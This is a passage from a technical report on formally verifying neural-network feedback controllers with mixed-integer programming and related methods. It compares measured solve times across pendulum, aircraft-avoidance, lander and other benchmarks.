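Badilla and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion after testing 96 networks that classify digits, built in four shapes. They compared exact bounds, bounds from linear programs, and "naive" bounds, which use a single number to limit all the inputs in a layer and are even looser than interval bounds. The linear programs came close to the exact bounds in most networks. The worst case was a network with ten layers of 100 ReLUs, where one linear-programming bound was twice as large as the exact one and the discrepancy grew exponentially from layer to layer.

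Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems with a one-hour time limit. Naive bounds worked well on the shallow networks, and exact bounds worked best on the deepest. Bounds from linear programs did best overall, and the authors recommend them as a rule of thumb. The rule is weakest at the deep end of this range, where a loop of even a few steps falls.

Badilla and colleagues and Sosnin and Tsay suggest combining the methods in opposite orders, but neither group tested its suggestion. Badilla and colleagues suggest naive bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle and mixed-integer programs for the last. This order makes sense because naive bounds are nearly exact in the first layers, and a full mixed-integer subproblem recovers the exact range in a late layer however loose the earlier constants are. Sosnin and Tsay mention using the tighter methods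 early and the faster ones later, which makes sense because early subproblems are small and their results benefit every later step. In a long loop, the late subproblems contain nearly the whole program, so only Sosnin and Tsay's order is practical unless windows keep those subproblems small.

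## Measured solve times as the horizon and the networks grow

Akintunde and colleagues timed their pendulum program in 2018 using their tool, NSVerify. It uses one large constant M in every big-M constraint, rather than computing bounds for individual ReLUs, and passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The solve times therefore measure the plain full-horizon encoding on a closed loop in which both the controller and the dynamics are neural networks.

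### The pendulum from one step to eight

The pendulum starts between vertical and π/64 (about 2.8 degrees) to the right, with a rightward angular velocity between 0 and 0.3. The solver checks whether the angle can still be ε or more after n steps. If the solver proves that it cannot, the controller has brought the angle below ε from every start in this range. Each step adds 246 binary variables to the program. The solve times are in seconds and were measured on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor.

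| Steps n | ε = π/70 | ε = π/100 | ε = π/200 | ε = π/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06† | 0.06† | 0.06† | 0.06† |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16† | 0.16† | 0.16† |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.34† |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 8.19 | 8.26 | 7.42 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 20.29 | 16.91 | 17.06 | 18.44 |
| 7 | 38.49 | 32.51 | 69.95 | 29.11 |
| 8 | 77.42 | 83.29 | 149.81 | 99.77 |

Going from one step to eight made the program eight times larger and the solve time 1,300 to 2,500 times longer. Each added step multiplied the solve time by 2.8 to 3.1 on average, though individual increases ranged from 1.6 to 7.5 times. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of motion. If the growth continued at the same rate, twelve steps would take one to four hours.

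For short horizons the program has a solution, because the controller has too little time to bring the angle within ε of zero. In one solution, with ε = π/100 (about 0.031) and two steps, the pendulum starts at 0.049 radians and the controller correctly applies torques of −1.54 and −0.93, but the angle falls only to 0.037. With enough steps no solution exists, and smaller values of ε require more steps.

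The torque limit alone determines the answer for the eight entries marked †. From the rightmost and fastest start, even full torque to the left leaves the pendulum at 0.051 radians after one step, 0.040 after two and 0.015 after three. The thresholds are 0.045, 0.031, 0.016 and 0.006 radians, so these eight programs have a solution whatever the controller does. The solver needed at most 0.34 seconds for each. But they are also among the smallest programs, so we can't tell from them whether finding a violation is easier than ruling one out.

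Akintunde and colleagues expected the times to fall as solvers improved. They used Gurobi 7.5, and the group had moved to Gurobi 9.1 by 2021, but its later papers report results for other systems or controllers, so the speed-up on this problem is not known from them. Exponential growth in solve time limits how many steps a faster solver can add. If each step multiplies the time by 2.9, a tenfold speed-up adds about two steps to the horizon that can be solved in the same time, and a hundredfold speed-up adds about four.

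The encoding was not unusually slow for its time. With a limit of two hours per property, NSVerify proved 63% of a benchmark of 81 true properties of single networks, while four other tools each proved between 30% and 69%.

### Proofs and counterexamples

A second pendulum experiment separates the two outcomes more clearly. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent controller with 16 ReLUs. At each step, the ReLUs take as inputs the current state and their 16 outputs from the previous step, so the controller's action can depend on everything it has observed. A ReLU network again approximates the dynamics, and the starting set is the same as in 2018.

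Unrolling the recurrent network turns its successive updates into successive layers, so the feed-forward encoding can be reused. Each observed state then has to be carried forward to the layer that uses it. One version carries the state as two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. The other first multiplies the state by the input weights and carries the resulting 16 numbers.

The property is that after n steps the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left. The first version gave these solve times, in seconds, on a laptop.

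| Steps n | ε = π/10 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/50 | ε = π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 1.068 | 6.092 | 0.125† |
| 4 | 2.176 | 5.359 | 0.182† | 0.198† |
| 5 | 10.04 | 0.293† | 0.317† | 0.294† |
| 6 | 13.99 | 0.367† | 0.357† | 0.359† |
| 7 | 31.93 | 0.497† | 0.488† | 0.478† |
| 8 | 0.689† | 0.660† | 0.696† | 0.703† |

Here † marks the cases where the property almost certainly fails. This controller can only push left or right with a force of 1, so the worst case is pushing left at every step, starting from rest at vertical. The pendulum's equations then give a lean of 0.023 radians after two steps, 0.046 after three, 0.079 after four, 0.123 after five, 0.248 after seven and 0.334 after eight. In the unmarked cases this lean stays within ε, so the property holds for any such controller. In the marked cases it exceeds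 ε, so the property fails if the trained controller does push left at every step. It seems to, since in the one counterexample that Akintunde and colleagues describe, it pushes left three times in a row from vertical.

In every column, the solve time rises with the number of steps until the property fails, then drops at the first step count where it fails. For ε = π/10, it drops from 32 seconds at seven steps to 0.7 seconds at eight. Between two and seven steps in that column, each added step multiplies the time for a proof by about 3.5. The time for a counterexample grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 per added step for ε = π/70, because the solver doesn't have to close every branch as it does for a proof.

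Counterexamples can still take minutes to find, though. With the other version of the unrolling, the eight-step programs had 11,130 variables instead of 4,970, and the solver took between 240 and 693 seconds to settle the same four cases. The smaller version was always faster from four steps on. Akintunde and colleagues describe it as faster throughout, but their figures for two and three steps contain a few small exceptions.

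### Carrying the memory forward

Both versions rebuild the controller's whole history at every step, so an eight-step program contains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) instead treats the layer's previous outputs as state variables that each step passes to the next, so eight steps need only eight copies.

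Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, compared the solve times of these two approaches and a third. They express requirements as formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Over a fixed number of steps, each formula reduces to a combination of checks on individual states, much as in the reach-avoid encoding.

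The comparison uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 ReLUs. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the non-linear dynamics with a piecewise-linear approximation and asked whether the craft's tilt stays below a given angle after t steps. The table shows solve times in seconds for a tilt limit of π/20, on a workstation with 16 processor cores and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

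| Steps t | Unrolling (2019) | Memory as state (2023) | Memory as state, with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1,724.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | time-out | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 8 | time-out | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 10 | time-out | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The third method first propagates bounds through the loop, which settled the first two steps without a mixed-integer program. At later steps, it uses the bounds to remove the binary variables of stable ReLUs. Hosseini and colleagues report a roughly tenfold speed-up for longer horizons, but at ten steps it is about fourfold for all three tilt limits they tried.

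On average, each added step multiplies the solve time by 4.3 with unrolling and by 1.9 with the memory as state. The better encoding therefore extended the horizon more than a faster computer could have. Even on a modern workstation, the 2019 method could not finish six steps.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested the same framework with two and four agents that share an environment and have to reach landmarks. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight ReLUs. Solve times again grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

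### Environments that can respond in several ways

The 2021 experiments by Akintunde and colleagues use controllers without memory in two environments, with up to three possible responses to each action. The dynamics of both environments are handwritten mixed-integer constraints, not networks. The tool can use either one program for all the responses or a separate program for every path, and it can solve the separate programs in sequence or in parallel. It discards a path without solving anything if the bounds alone rule out a violation.

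The aircraft system VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each advisory it may have issued a second earlier. Each network has five layers of 20 ReLUs. At the start, the other aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it at a fixed rate. The query is whether the two can be within 100 feet vertically after ten steps. Solve times are in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

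| Initial descent (feet per second) | One program | Separate programs, in sequence | Separate programs, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.48 | 170 | 172 |
| 31.5 | 0.26 | 169 | 171 |
| 37.5 | 2.66 | 179 | 181 |
| 39.0 | 68 | 987 | 563 |
| 39.5 | 1,302 | 1,855 | 1,109 |
| 40.0 | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |
| 40.5 | 1,552 | time-out | 3,435 |
| 43.5 | time-out | time-out | time-out |

Ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Generating and discarding them takes about 170 seconds, even when solving the single program takes less than half a second. Parallel solving helps only when some programs remain after this stage. In those cases, it was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast in the runs that both methods finished.

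Frozen lake gave the opposite ranking. Its controller has two layers of 32 ReLUs, and the agent starts on one known tile. The single program took 9.5 seconds to prove that the agent avoids the holes for five steps, 241 seconds for six and 3,476 for eight, and it did not finish nine steps within an hour. The separate programs took 10 seconds for eight steps and 111 for ten. The single program was much faster at finding runs that miss the goal, taking 31 seconds for ten steps.

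The difference comes from the bounds. The state is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. Suppose the agent may slide to tile 4, 6 or 8. A program for one path has the exact next state, but a single program for all paths needs bounds that cover all three tiles. It therefore lets each of the three numbers range from 0 to 1, which also admits states with the agent on all three tiles or on none. Propagating these bounds through the controller loosens them further. In VerticalCAS, the bounds stayed tight for ten steps in most cases, and a single program was best when they did.

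### Better predictors than the number of neurons

The number of ReLUs multiplied by the number of steps predicts solve time poorly. The four longest full-horizon tests show this, even allowing for the different computers they ran on.

| Loop | Dynamics | Steps | ReLUs, all steps | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2018 | Networks for sine and cosine | 8 | about 1,970 | 77–150 |
| VerticalCAS, one program | Written by hand | 10 | at least 1,000 | 0.26 to over 3,600 |
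| Lunar Lander, with bounds | Piecewise-linear approximation | 10 | 640 | 396–553 |
| Frozen lake safety, one program | Written by hand | 8 | 512 | 3,476 |

The loop with the fewest ReLUs took far longer than the one with the most. Four other properties of a query are more closely related to its difficulty, but the experiments isolate some of them better than others.

Branching depends on the ReLUs that the bounds leave unstable. In Lunar Lander, the last two methods ran on the same controller, query and computer, so the fourfold gain at ten steps comes from the propagated bounds. But the bounds both remove binary variables and tighten the constants of those that remain, and the test does not separate these two effects.

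The width of the starting set affects how many units are unstable. In the earlier two-step example, all four ReLUs are unstable under interval bounds when x₀ lies between −1 and 1. When x₀ lies between 0.5 and 1, all four are active under the same bounds, so the program needs no binary variables even though the networks and horizon are unchanged. None of the experiments above varied the width while keeping everything else fixed. Frozen lake shows that a narrow starting set does not guarantee a short solve, since it starts from a single point and the environment's branching then widens the bounds.

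Evidence about depth is mixed. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a pole on a cart stays balanced forever, using four different angle limits. A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 ReLUs took between 5 and 12 seconds per limit. One with a single layer of 32 took 41 seconds for one limit and 7,571 for another, and timed out on the other two. The deeper controller was slower when they checked whether a pendulum eventually swings upright. A single layer of 20 took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, while two layers of 10 took 8,626 seconds once and timed out three times. They trained each controller separately, so the controllers differ in behavior as well as shape. The four-step tests by Sosnin and Tsay come closer to isolating depth. All their controllers had 60 ReLUs, and the solver left problems unfinished only when the ReLUs were in six layers instead of one.

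The experiments best isolate how solve time depends on the distance between the property and failure. In both pendulum tests, the programs in a row of the table differ only in ε. Changing ε changed the time by a factor of two at eight steps in the 2018 test, and by a factor of 67 at seven steps in the recurrent test, where it also changed the answer. The largest effect was in VerticalCAS, where changing the initial descent rate from 31.5 to 40 feet per second raised the time from 0.26 seconds to 29 minutes, with the same networks, horizon and width of starting interval. Akintunde and colleagues believe that the hard cases lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. However, the descent rate also changes which advisories are possible, and the bounds become looser in these cases, so the distance to failure is not the only thing that varies.

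Branch and bound is likely to take longest when a property holds or fails by a small margin. If the property holds by a wide margin, loose relaxations are enough to discard most branches. If it fails by a wide margin, many trajectories violate it and the solver soon finds one. With a small margin, the solver has to keep branching until the relaxation error is smaller than that margin. A longer horizon can therefore take less time to solve. At a descent of 39 feet per second, the single program took 228 seconds for nine steps and 68 seconds for ten.

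An analyst therefore cannot predict the solve time from the architecture alone. For the same loop, the solver may finish in a second at one threshold and time out at a slightly different one, and the hardest thresholds determine the size of the safety margin.

### How large the controller has to be

A smaller controller network adds fewer ReLUs at each step of the horizon. In *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, Li and You (2026) derive explicit bounds on the width and depth that suffice for a network imitating MPC to respect the action limits and keep the closed loop stable. The plant is a known linear system, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with no dynamics network.

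When MPC uses the full permitted action, even a small imitation error can push the network's action past the limit. Li and You therefore tighten the limits before training. Suppose a torque must stay between −2 and 2 and the network may differ from MPC by at most 0.2. Their rule clips the training targets to between −1.9 and 1.9 and requires the network to match them to within 0.1. The network's torque then stays between −2 and 2 and differs from the MPC torque by at most 0.2.

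With a uniform error limit δ, they prove that the state converges to a region around the target whose size is proportional to δ. Earlier analyses gave a region proportional to √δ, which is larger when δ is small. The required network size follows from a known approximation theorem. For a function with bounded slope on n state variables, a ReLU network of width about N and depth about L can reach an error proportional to

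(N² L² ln N)^(−1/n).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error multiplies N·L, and so roughly the number of ReLUs, by 2^(n/2), which is two for two state variables and eight for six.

Li and You reduce this growth by requiring less accuracy farther from the target. They rescale the network's input and output by a state-dependent factor. As the target region's size r shrinks, the size bound then grows only as a power of log(1/r) rather than a power of 1/r. The rescaling could complicate verification, because if the factor varies continuously with the state, the controller is generally no longer piecewise linear and the exact encoding does not apply.

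The theorems prove that a suitable network of a given size exists. Li and You leave open how to train one, so an analyst would still have to verify the trained controller. The bounds give sufficient sizes, so a smaller network may also work. The bounds limit how many ReLUs the controller adds per step, but not how many of those are unstable.

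## Comparisons with methods that avoid one large program

In the full-horizon tests, each added time step multiplied the solve time by roughly two to four. Several verification methods avoid solving one program with T copies of the controller and dynamics networks. Some solve a small program for each step. Others keep the binary variables in a set representation and postpone the search over their values, check a condition on a single step, or propagate linear bounds without a mixed-integer solver. Most of the published tests use a plant given by equations, without the ReLUs that a dynamics network would add, so the reported times do not carry over directly to a learned model.

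### Reachable sets, one step at a time

Suppose a box, meaning one interval per state variable, contains every state the loop can reach at step t. Minimising and maximising each variable of the next state over this box gives a box for step t + 1. Each minimisation or maximisation is a separate program with only one copy of the networks. With s state variables and T steps, an analyst solves 2sT of these small programs instead of one large one. The loop is safe if no box touches the unsafe set, and it reaches its goal if some box lies entirely inside the goal set.

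This method loses no precision in the two-step example. The state has one variable, and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so the boxes are the exact ranges [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.25]. Programs with two binaries each are enough to show that x₂ cannot reach 0.3.

Two state variables are enough for errors to appear. Take a loop that turns the state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by a fifth:

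x⁺ = 0.8(x − y)/√2,  y⁺ = 0.8(x + y)/√2,

with x and y both starting between −1 and 1. After one step, the reachable set is a smaller square standing on one corner. The box around it extends 1.13 in each direction, further than the starting square, and its corners are states that no trajectory reaches. The next step starts from the whole box, including those corners. After ten steps the true set extends 0.107 in each direction and the box extends 3.44. The loop converges and every program was solved exactly, yet the boxes keep growing. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

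Covering two steps per program removes the error in this example, because two turns of 45 degrees line the square up with the axes again. A program that covers k steps contains k copies of the networks, and k = T gives the full-horizon encoding. A larger k generally reduces wrapping error but makes each program larger.

A failed check is also less informative with boxes than with the full-horizon program. If a box overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain no reachable state, so the result is inconclusive and there is no trajectory to inspect. The goal check is stricter than the reach-avoid property, because it requires all the states to be inside the goal at the same step, while the property lets different starting states arrive at different times.

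### Polyhedral enclosures

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to plants given by nonlinear equations, such as a car whose position changes by its speed times the sine and cosine of its heading. Its tool, OvertPoly, places a grid over the current box and computes a lower and an upper value of the nonlinear function at each grid point. It then divides the grid into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates the values across each one. The function lies between the two resulting surfaces, which are made of flat pieces, and binary variables select the piece that applies. The controller keeps its usual big-M encoding.

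The gap between the two surfaces adds its own error at every step. A ReLU dynamics network would avoid this error because the program encodes the network exactly, but it would need many more binary variables than these equations do. The equations for TORA, a benchmark with an actuated cart, contain a single sine.

OvertPoly handled longer horizons than the full-horizon tests, which stopped at eight or ten steps. In 12 seconds, it verified 50 steps of a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. For the car whose model includes a sine and cosine, OvertPoly covered 50 steps in five blocks of ten, which took 66 minutes. But the starting sets were small. The second car's starting position varied by only 0.05 in each direction, and in a 30-step test Akinwande and colleagues counted just five unstable ReLUs for its controller, which has 500.

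OvertPoly computes enclosures faster than an older tool, OVERTVerify, but they are looser. OVERTVerify also uses mixed-integer programs, but its tighter treatment of the equations takes more computation. OvertPoly's final set was about 2% larger in volume on the car-following problem, 4% larger on TORA and 60% larger on the second car. Treating products more tightly within OvertPoly reduced the volume by 56% after only five steps of the second car and added four seconds of computation. Akinwande and colleagues expect this difference to grow with the horizon, because errors accumulate.

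They also varied k on an aircraft model with six state variables. OVERTVerify took more than three hours at k = 3, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even at k = 20. However, OvertPoly's sets at k = 20 were several orders of magnitude looser.

OvertPoly's running time depended more on how the controller was trained than on its size. It took 562 seconds to compute 20 steps with the original TORA controller, which has three layers of 100 ReLUs. Akinwande and colleagues trained another network of the same shape to imitate MPC, and the same query took 2 seconds. Doubling the width of each layer increased the time to only 3 seconds.

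### Working from both ends

A backward analysis can replace the last few forward steps. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) run F steps forwards from the starting set and B steps backwards from the unsafe set or the goal, with F + B = T. The plants are again given by equations.

For safety, the backward part encloses all the states that could enter the unsafe set within B steps. The loop is safe if every forward box misses the unsafe set and the last one also misses this enclosure. For the goal, FABRIC needs a set from which every trajectory reaches it. An enclosure is unsuitable because it may include states that miss the goal. FABRIC therefore proposes a box, for example by sampling states and keeping those that reach the goal, and accepts the box only if a forward analysis proves that every trajectory from it reaches the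 goal.

The backward programs begin with loose big-M constants, because the earlier state is known only to lie somewhere in the operating domain. FABRIC therefore solves for a box of possible earlier states, recomputes the constants over that box and repeats. On the aircraft model, this refinement made the enclosure about 200 times smaller after five backward steps, but raised the computing time from 1–2.5 minutes to 10–20 minutes.

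The table shows times in seconds for medium-sized controllers. The forward-only runs use OvertPoly's method.

| System | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward only | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Aircraft | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

One forward run checks both properties, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so a full reach-avoid check takes the sum of its two times. In total, FABRIC takes less than half as long as forward analysis on the car, nearly twice as long on the aircraft and over seven times as long on TORA. On the car, it replaces only three of the 50 steps. Much of the saving probably comes from the last forward program, which covers seven steps instead of ten.

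### Branch and bound without a mixed-integer solver

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. Its verifier, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term of the plant's equations between two planes over the current box and adjusts the planes' slopes by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. Bounds can then pass through the controller and the equations together.

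If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER branches. It can fix a controller ReLU as active or inactive, as a MILP solver does, or split the range of a state variable in two. It can split a range at any time step, and the split tightens every enclosure that depends on that variable. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

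By default, CLIPPER computes one box per step. When a check fails, CLIPPER propagates bounds over several steps to keep the dependencies that boxes discard.

The tests use 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. All the plants are given by equations. The requirement holds in eight problems, and the table shows the time in seconds to prove it. CORA is an established tool that propagates curved sets instead of solving mixed-integer programs. A dash marks a failed or inconclusive run, and "n/a" marks a problem that the tool does not support.

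| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60 |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | n/a | n/a | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | n/a | n/a | 265 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | n/a | n/a | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | n/a | n/a | – |
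| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | n/a | n/a | – |

On the three problems that the mixed-integer tools support, CLIPPER was 24 to 800 times faster than OvertPoly. Part of this speedup may come from the graphics processor. Most of the unsupported problems have controllers with activations other than ReLU, which the exact encoding cannot represent.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping, which occurs because the reachable set in these systems rotates as the heading changes. CORA's sets can follow the rotation, but CLIPPER has to cut its boxes into more pieces.

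In the 2025 tests of OvertPoly, CORA could not verify TORA and crashed on the car. In the 2026 tests, it proved both requirements within 14 seconds. CORA's performance depends on its settings, so its earlier failures are weak evidence that mixed-integer programs were necessary.

CLIPPER would not need enclosures for a ReLU dynamics network, because bounds pass through ReLUs directly. However, the search would have to branch on unstable ReLUs in both the dynamics and the controller. No published test measures how much this would slow it down.

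### Hybrid zonotopes

A different set representation avoids the wrapping effect. A zonotope is a set of points

c + g₁ξ₁ + … + g_mξ_m,

where each factor ξ_i ranges from −1 to 1. The fixed vectors g_i are called generators. The starting square in the rotation example is a zonotope with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each step turns and shrinks these two vectors, so the set stays exact however long the loop runs.

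A ReLU bends the set into a shape that a plain zonotope cannot represent. A hybrid zonotope can represent it because it adds binary factors, which equal −1 or 1, and linear equations that the factors must satisfy. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with n ReLUs needs 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n constraints.

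The count follows from a single ReLU. Let its input v lie between −a and a and let y be its output. The parallelogram

0 ≤ y ≤ a,  v ≤ y ≤ v + a

contains the ReLU's graph. A second parallelogram of the same shape can take two positions, which the binary factor selects. In one position all its points satisfy y ≤ v, and in the other they satisfy y ≤ 0. Its overlap with the first parallelogram is then exactly the active or the inactive part of the graph. Each parallelogram has two generators, which makes four continuous generators. Two equations ensure that both parallelograms describe the same point (v, y), and a third sets v equal to the weighted sum from the previous layer.

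These are the big-M constraints in another form. Substituting δ = (1 + ξ)/2 for the binary factor ξ gives the encoding from the background section with L = −a and U = a, so the linear relaxation is no tighter than that of the big-M encoding. Ortiz and colleagues use one a for the whole network, which usually makes the relaxation looser than it would be with separate bounds for each unit.

Their closed loop has a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with known matrices. If the state has s variables, k steps add 4kn continuous generators, kn binary generators and k(3n + s) constraints to those of the starting set. A dynamics network encoded the same way would add generators and constraints at the same rates per ReLU. For the pendulum, each step would add 984 continuous generators and at least 738 constraints, which is similar in size to NSVerify's program.

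Building a hybrid zonotope takes only matrix operations, even for a long horizon. But checking whether it touches an unsafe region, or finding how far it extends in some direction, requires solving a mixed-integer program with kn binary variables. The hybrid zonotope therefore stores the full-horizon program without making it easier to solve. Its advantage is that the set representing the network can be reused when the starting set changes, as long as the inputs remain between −a and a.

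Ortiz and colleagues tested a controller with 12 ReLUs, trained to imitate MPC on a system with two state variables. After five steps the set had 60 binary factors, but only eight of their 2⁶⁰ combinations satisfied the equations, each corresponding to a different sequence of affine control laws. The final set lay inside the goal. Ortiz and colleagues do not report run times for this test, so the results do not show whether a solver finds the few feasible combinations quickly in larger loops.

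Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a setting closer to this report's, in which both the plant model and the controller are recurrent ReLU networks. They build a set of pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is a starting state and x_t is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x₁ to the starting set gives the states reachable at step t, and restricting x_t to an unsafe set gives the starting states that lead there. The same set of pairs therefore serves both forward and backward analysis, and the backward set does not have to be guessed.

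Like Hosseini and Lomuscio's encoding, the construction passes the networks' memory from step to step. Each step still adds a binary for every unstable ReLU. To keep the number of binaries within a fixed limit, Zhang and Xu rank these units by the area of their triangle relaxation, −LU/2, and relax some of them. For example, relaxing a unit with L = −0.1 and U = 2 gives a triangle of area 0.1, compared with 0.5 for L = −1 and U = 1. The resulting set still contains every reachable state, and it is exact if the limit is high enough to keep all the binaries.

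### Certificates that need only one step

An analyst can also replace the question about T steps with a condition on a single step. The best-known certificate of this kind is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and which decreases at every step. Suppose that

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ε)V(x)

for every state x in a region, with a fixed ε between 0 and 1. As long as a trajectory stays in the region, V shrinks at least geometrically and the state approaches the target.

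The solver checks the condition by maximising V(x⁺) − (1 − ε)V(x) over the region. The condition holds if the maximum is not positive. If V is itself a ReLU network with N_V units, the program has at most N_π + N_f + 2N_V binaries, because it contains V once for the current state and once for the next. This number does not depend on T, although the result covers every future step.

An invariance check is even simpler. A set is invariant if the loop never leaves it after entering. In the two-step example, x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.25. From any state in this interval, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.125, so the interval is invariant. The state therefore stays below 0.3 at step 2 and at all later steps. Proving invariance takes a program for one step, with at most two binaries.

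The difficulty is finding the certificate. The rotation example shows what can go wrong. A natural candidate is V = max(|x|, |y|), but at the point (1, 1) it rises from 1 to 1.13 in one step, and the check fails. The loop is nevertheless stable. A different candidate,

V = max(|x|, |y|, |x + y|/√2, |x − y|/√2),

shrinks by exactly a fifth at every step, since a turn of 45 degrees only swaps its four terms. It also limits how long the loop takes to reach a goal. V is at most 1.41 on the starting square, so after 12 steps it is below 0.1.

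A failed check shows that the candidate certificate is invalid, but the loop may still satisfy the requirement. The solver returns a state that violates the one-step condition, but that state may lie on a safe trajectory. A solution to a full-horizon program, by contrast, is a trajectory that violates the requirement itself.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, by Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), uses violations of the Lyapunov conditions to improve a candidate Lyapunov function V. The learned dynamics, the controller and most of V are neural networks. A mixed-integer program searches for the state with the largest violation. If it finds one, training adjusts the controller and V to remove the violation, and the solver checks again. Dai and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions.

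Even after a successful check, a trajectory could leave the region before it converges, and V might not decrease outside the region. Dai and colleagues therefore look for a large set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies inside the region. Since V decreases, no trajectory can leave such a set, and every trajectory that starts in it converges. The certified starting set may be much smaller than the region the solver checked.

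The check also has no margin at the target state. V is zero there both before and after the step, so the maximum cannot be below zero, and the solver has to prove that it is exactly zero. Queries with small margins tend to be the slowest for branch and bound, and they are the most sensitive to rounding errors.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn start from a controller already known to be stable, such as an MPC scheme, so they don't need to search for a new Lyapunov function V. They replace this baseline with a neural network that takes less computation to run. They derive a limit on how far the network's action may differ from the baseline's without losing stability, and check that the network stays within it by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program. The plant is linear and given by equations. The analyst needs a stable baseline and a Lyapunov function for it, and a network that fails the check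 may still stabilise the system in a different way.

For a learned dynamics model, such a baseline may not exist. Akinwande and colleagues note in describing FABRIC that certificates are often hard to compute in practice. A one-step certificate therefore moves much of the work from the solver to the search for V.

### Linear bounds and controllers trained for verification

Linear bound propagation through all T copies of the networks can also replace the mixed-integer program instead of just supplying its constants. In the two-step example, α-CROWN's bounds are exact, so they are enough to answer the query.

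Each bound needs a pass back through all the earlier steps, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the horizon, much more slowly than in a worst-case search. But the bounds still become looser as the steps accumulate. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step tests, they left very large gaps for deep controllers even though the plant was linear. With an ordinary controller and a learned model, a proof would often fail because the bounds are loose, not because the loop is unsafe.

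Training can tighten the bounds, because they depend smoothly enough on the controller's weights for gradient descent to work. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, by Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), trains a controller both to earn a high reward and to be provably safe. The dynamics are a neural network, so this is one of the few studies that address the same loop as the full-horizon encoding.

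Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik start training with a short horizon. Once the verifier can prove safety over it, they lengthen the horizon and continue training from the current controller. The verifier runs many times during training, so it reuses information from earlier runs. For harder problems, they train several controllers and verify each for its own part of the starting set. Each proof is then easier because it covers a smaller set of states. The system uses the controller verified for the part that contains its starting state.

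In tests on five control problems, the controllers had verified safety over horizons up to ten times longer than those of the best earlier methods, and they kept a high reward. They also had no safety violations in complete simulated episodes, but these episodes last longer than the verified horizons, so safety is guaranteed only for the verified part.

These horizons cannot be compared directly with those of NSVerify, which has to verify the controller it is given. In the TORA result, a network of the same shape took 2 seconds instead of 562, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from the controller and would also benefit a mixed-integer solver. An analyst can use this only if they are free to retrain the controller.

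## Experiments with predictive control on learned dynamics

The methods so far check an existing controller. In model predictive control, the solver computes the control inputs instead, so the dynamics network is the only network in the program.

### A known start and free actions

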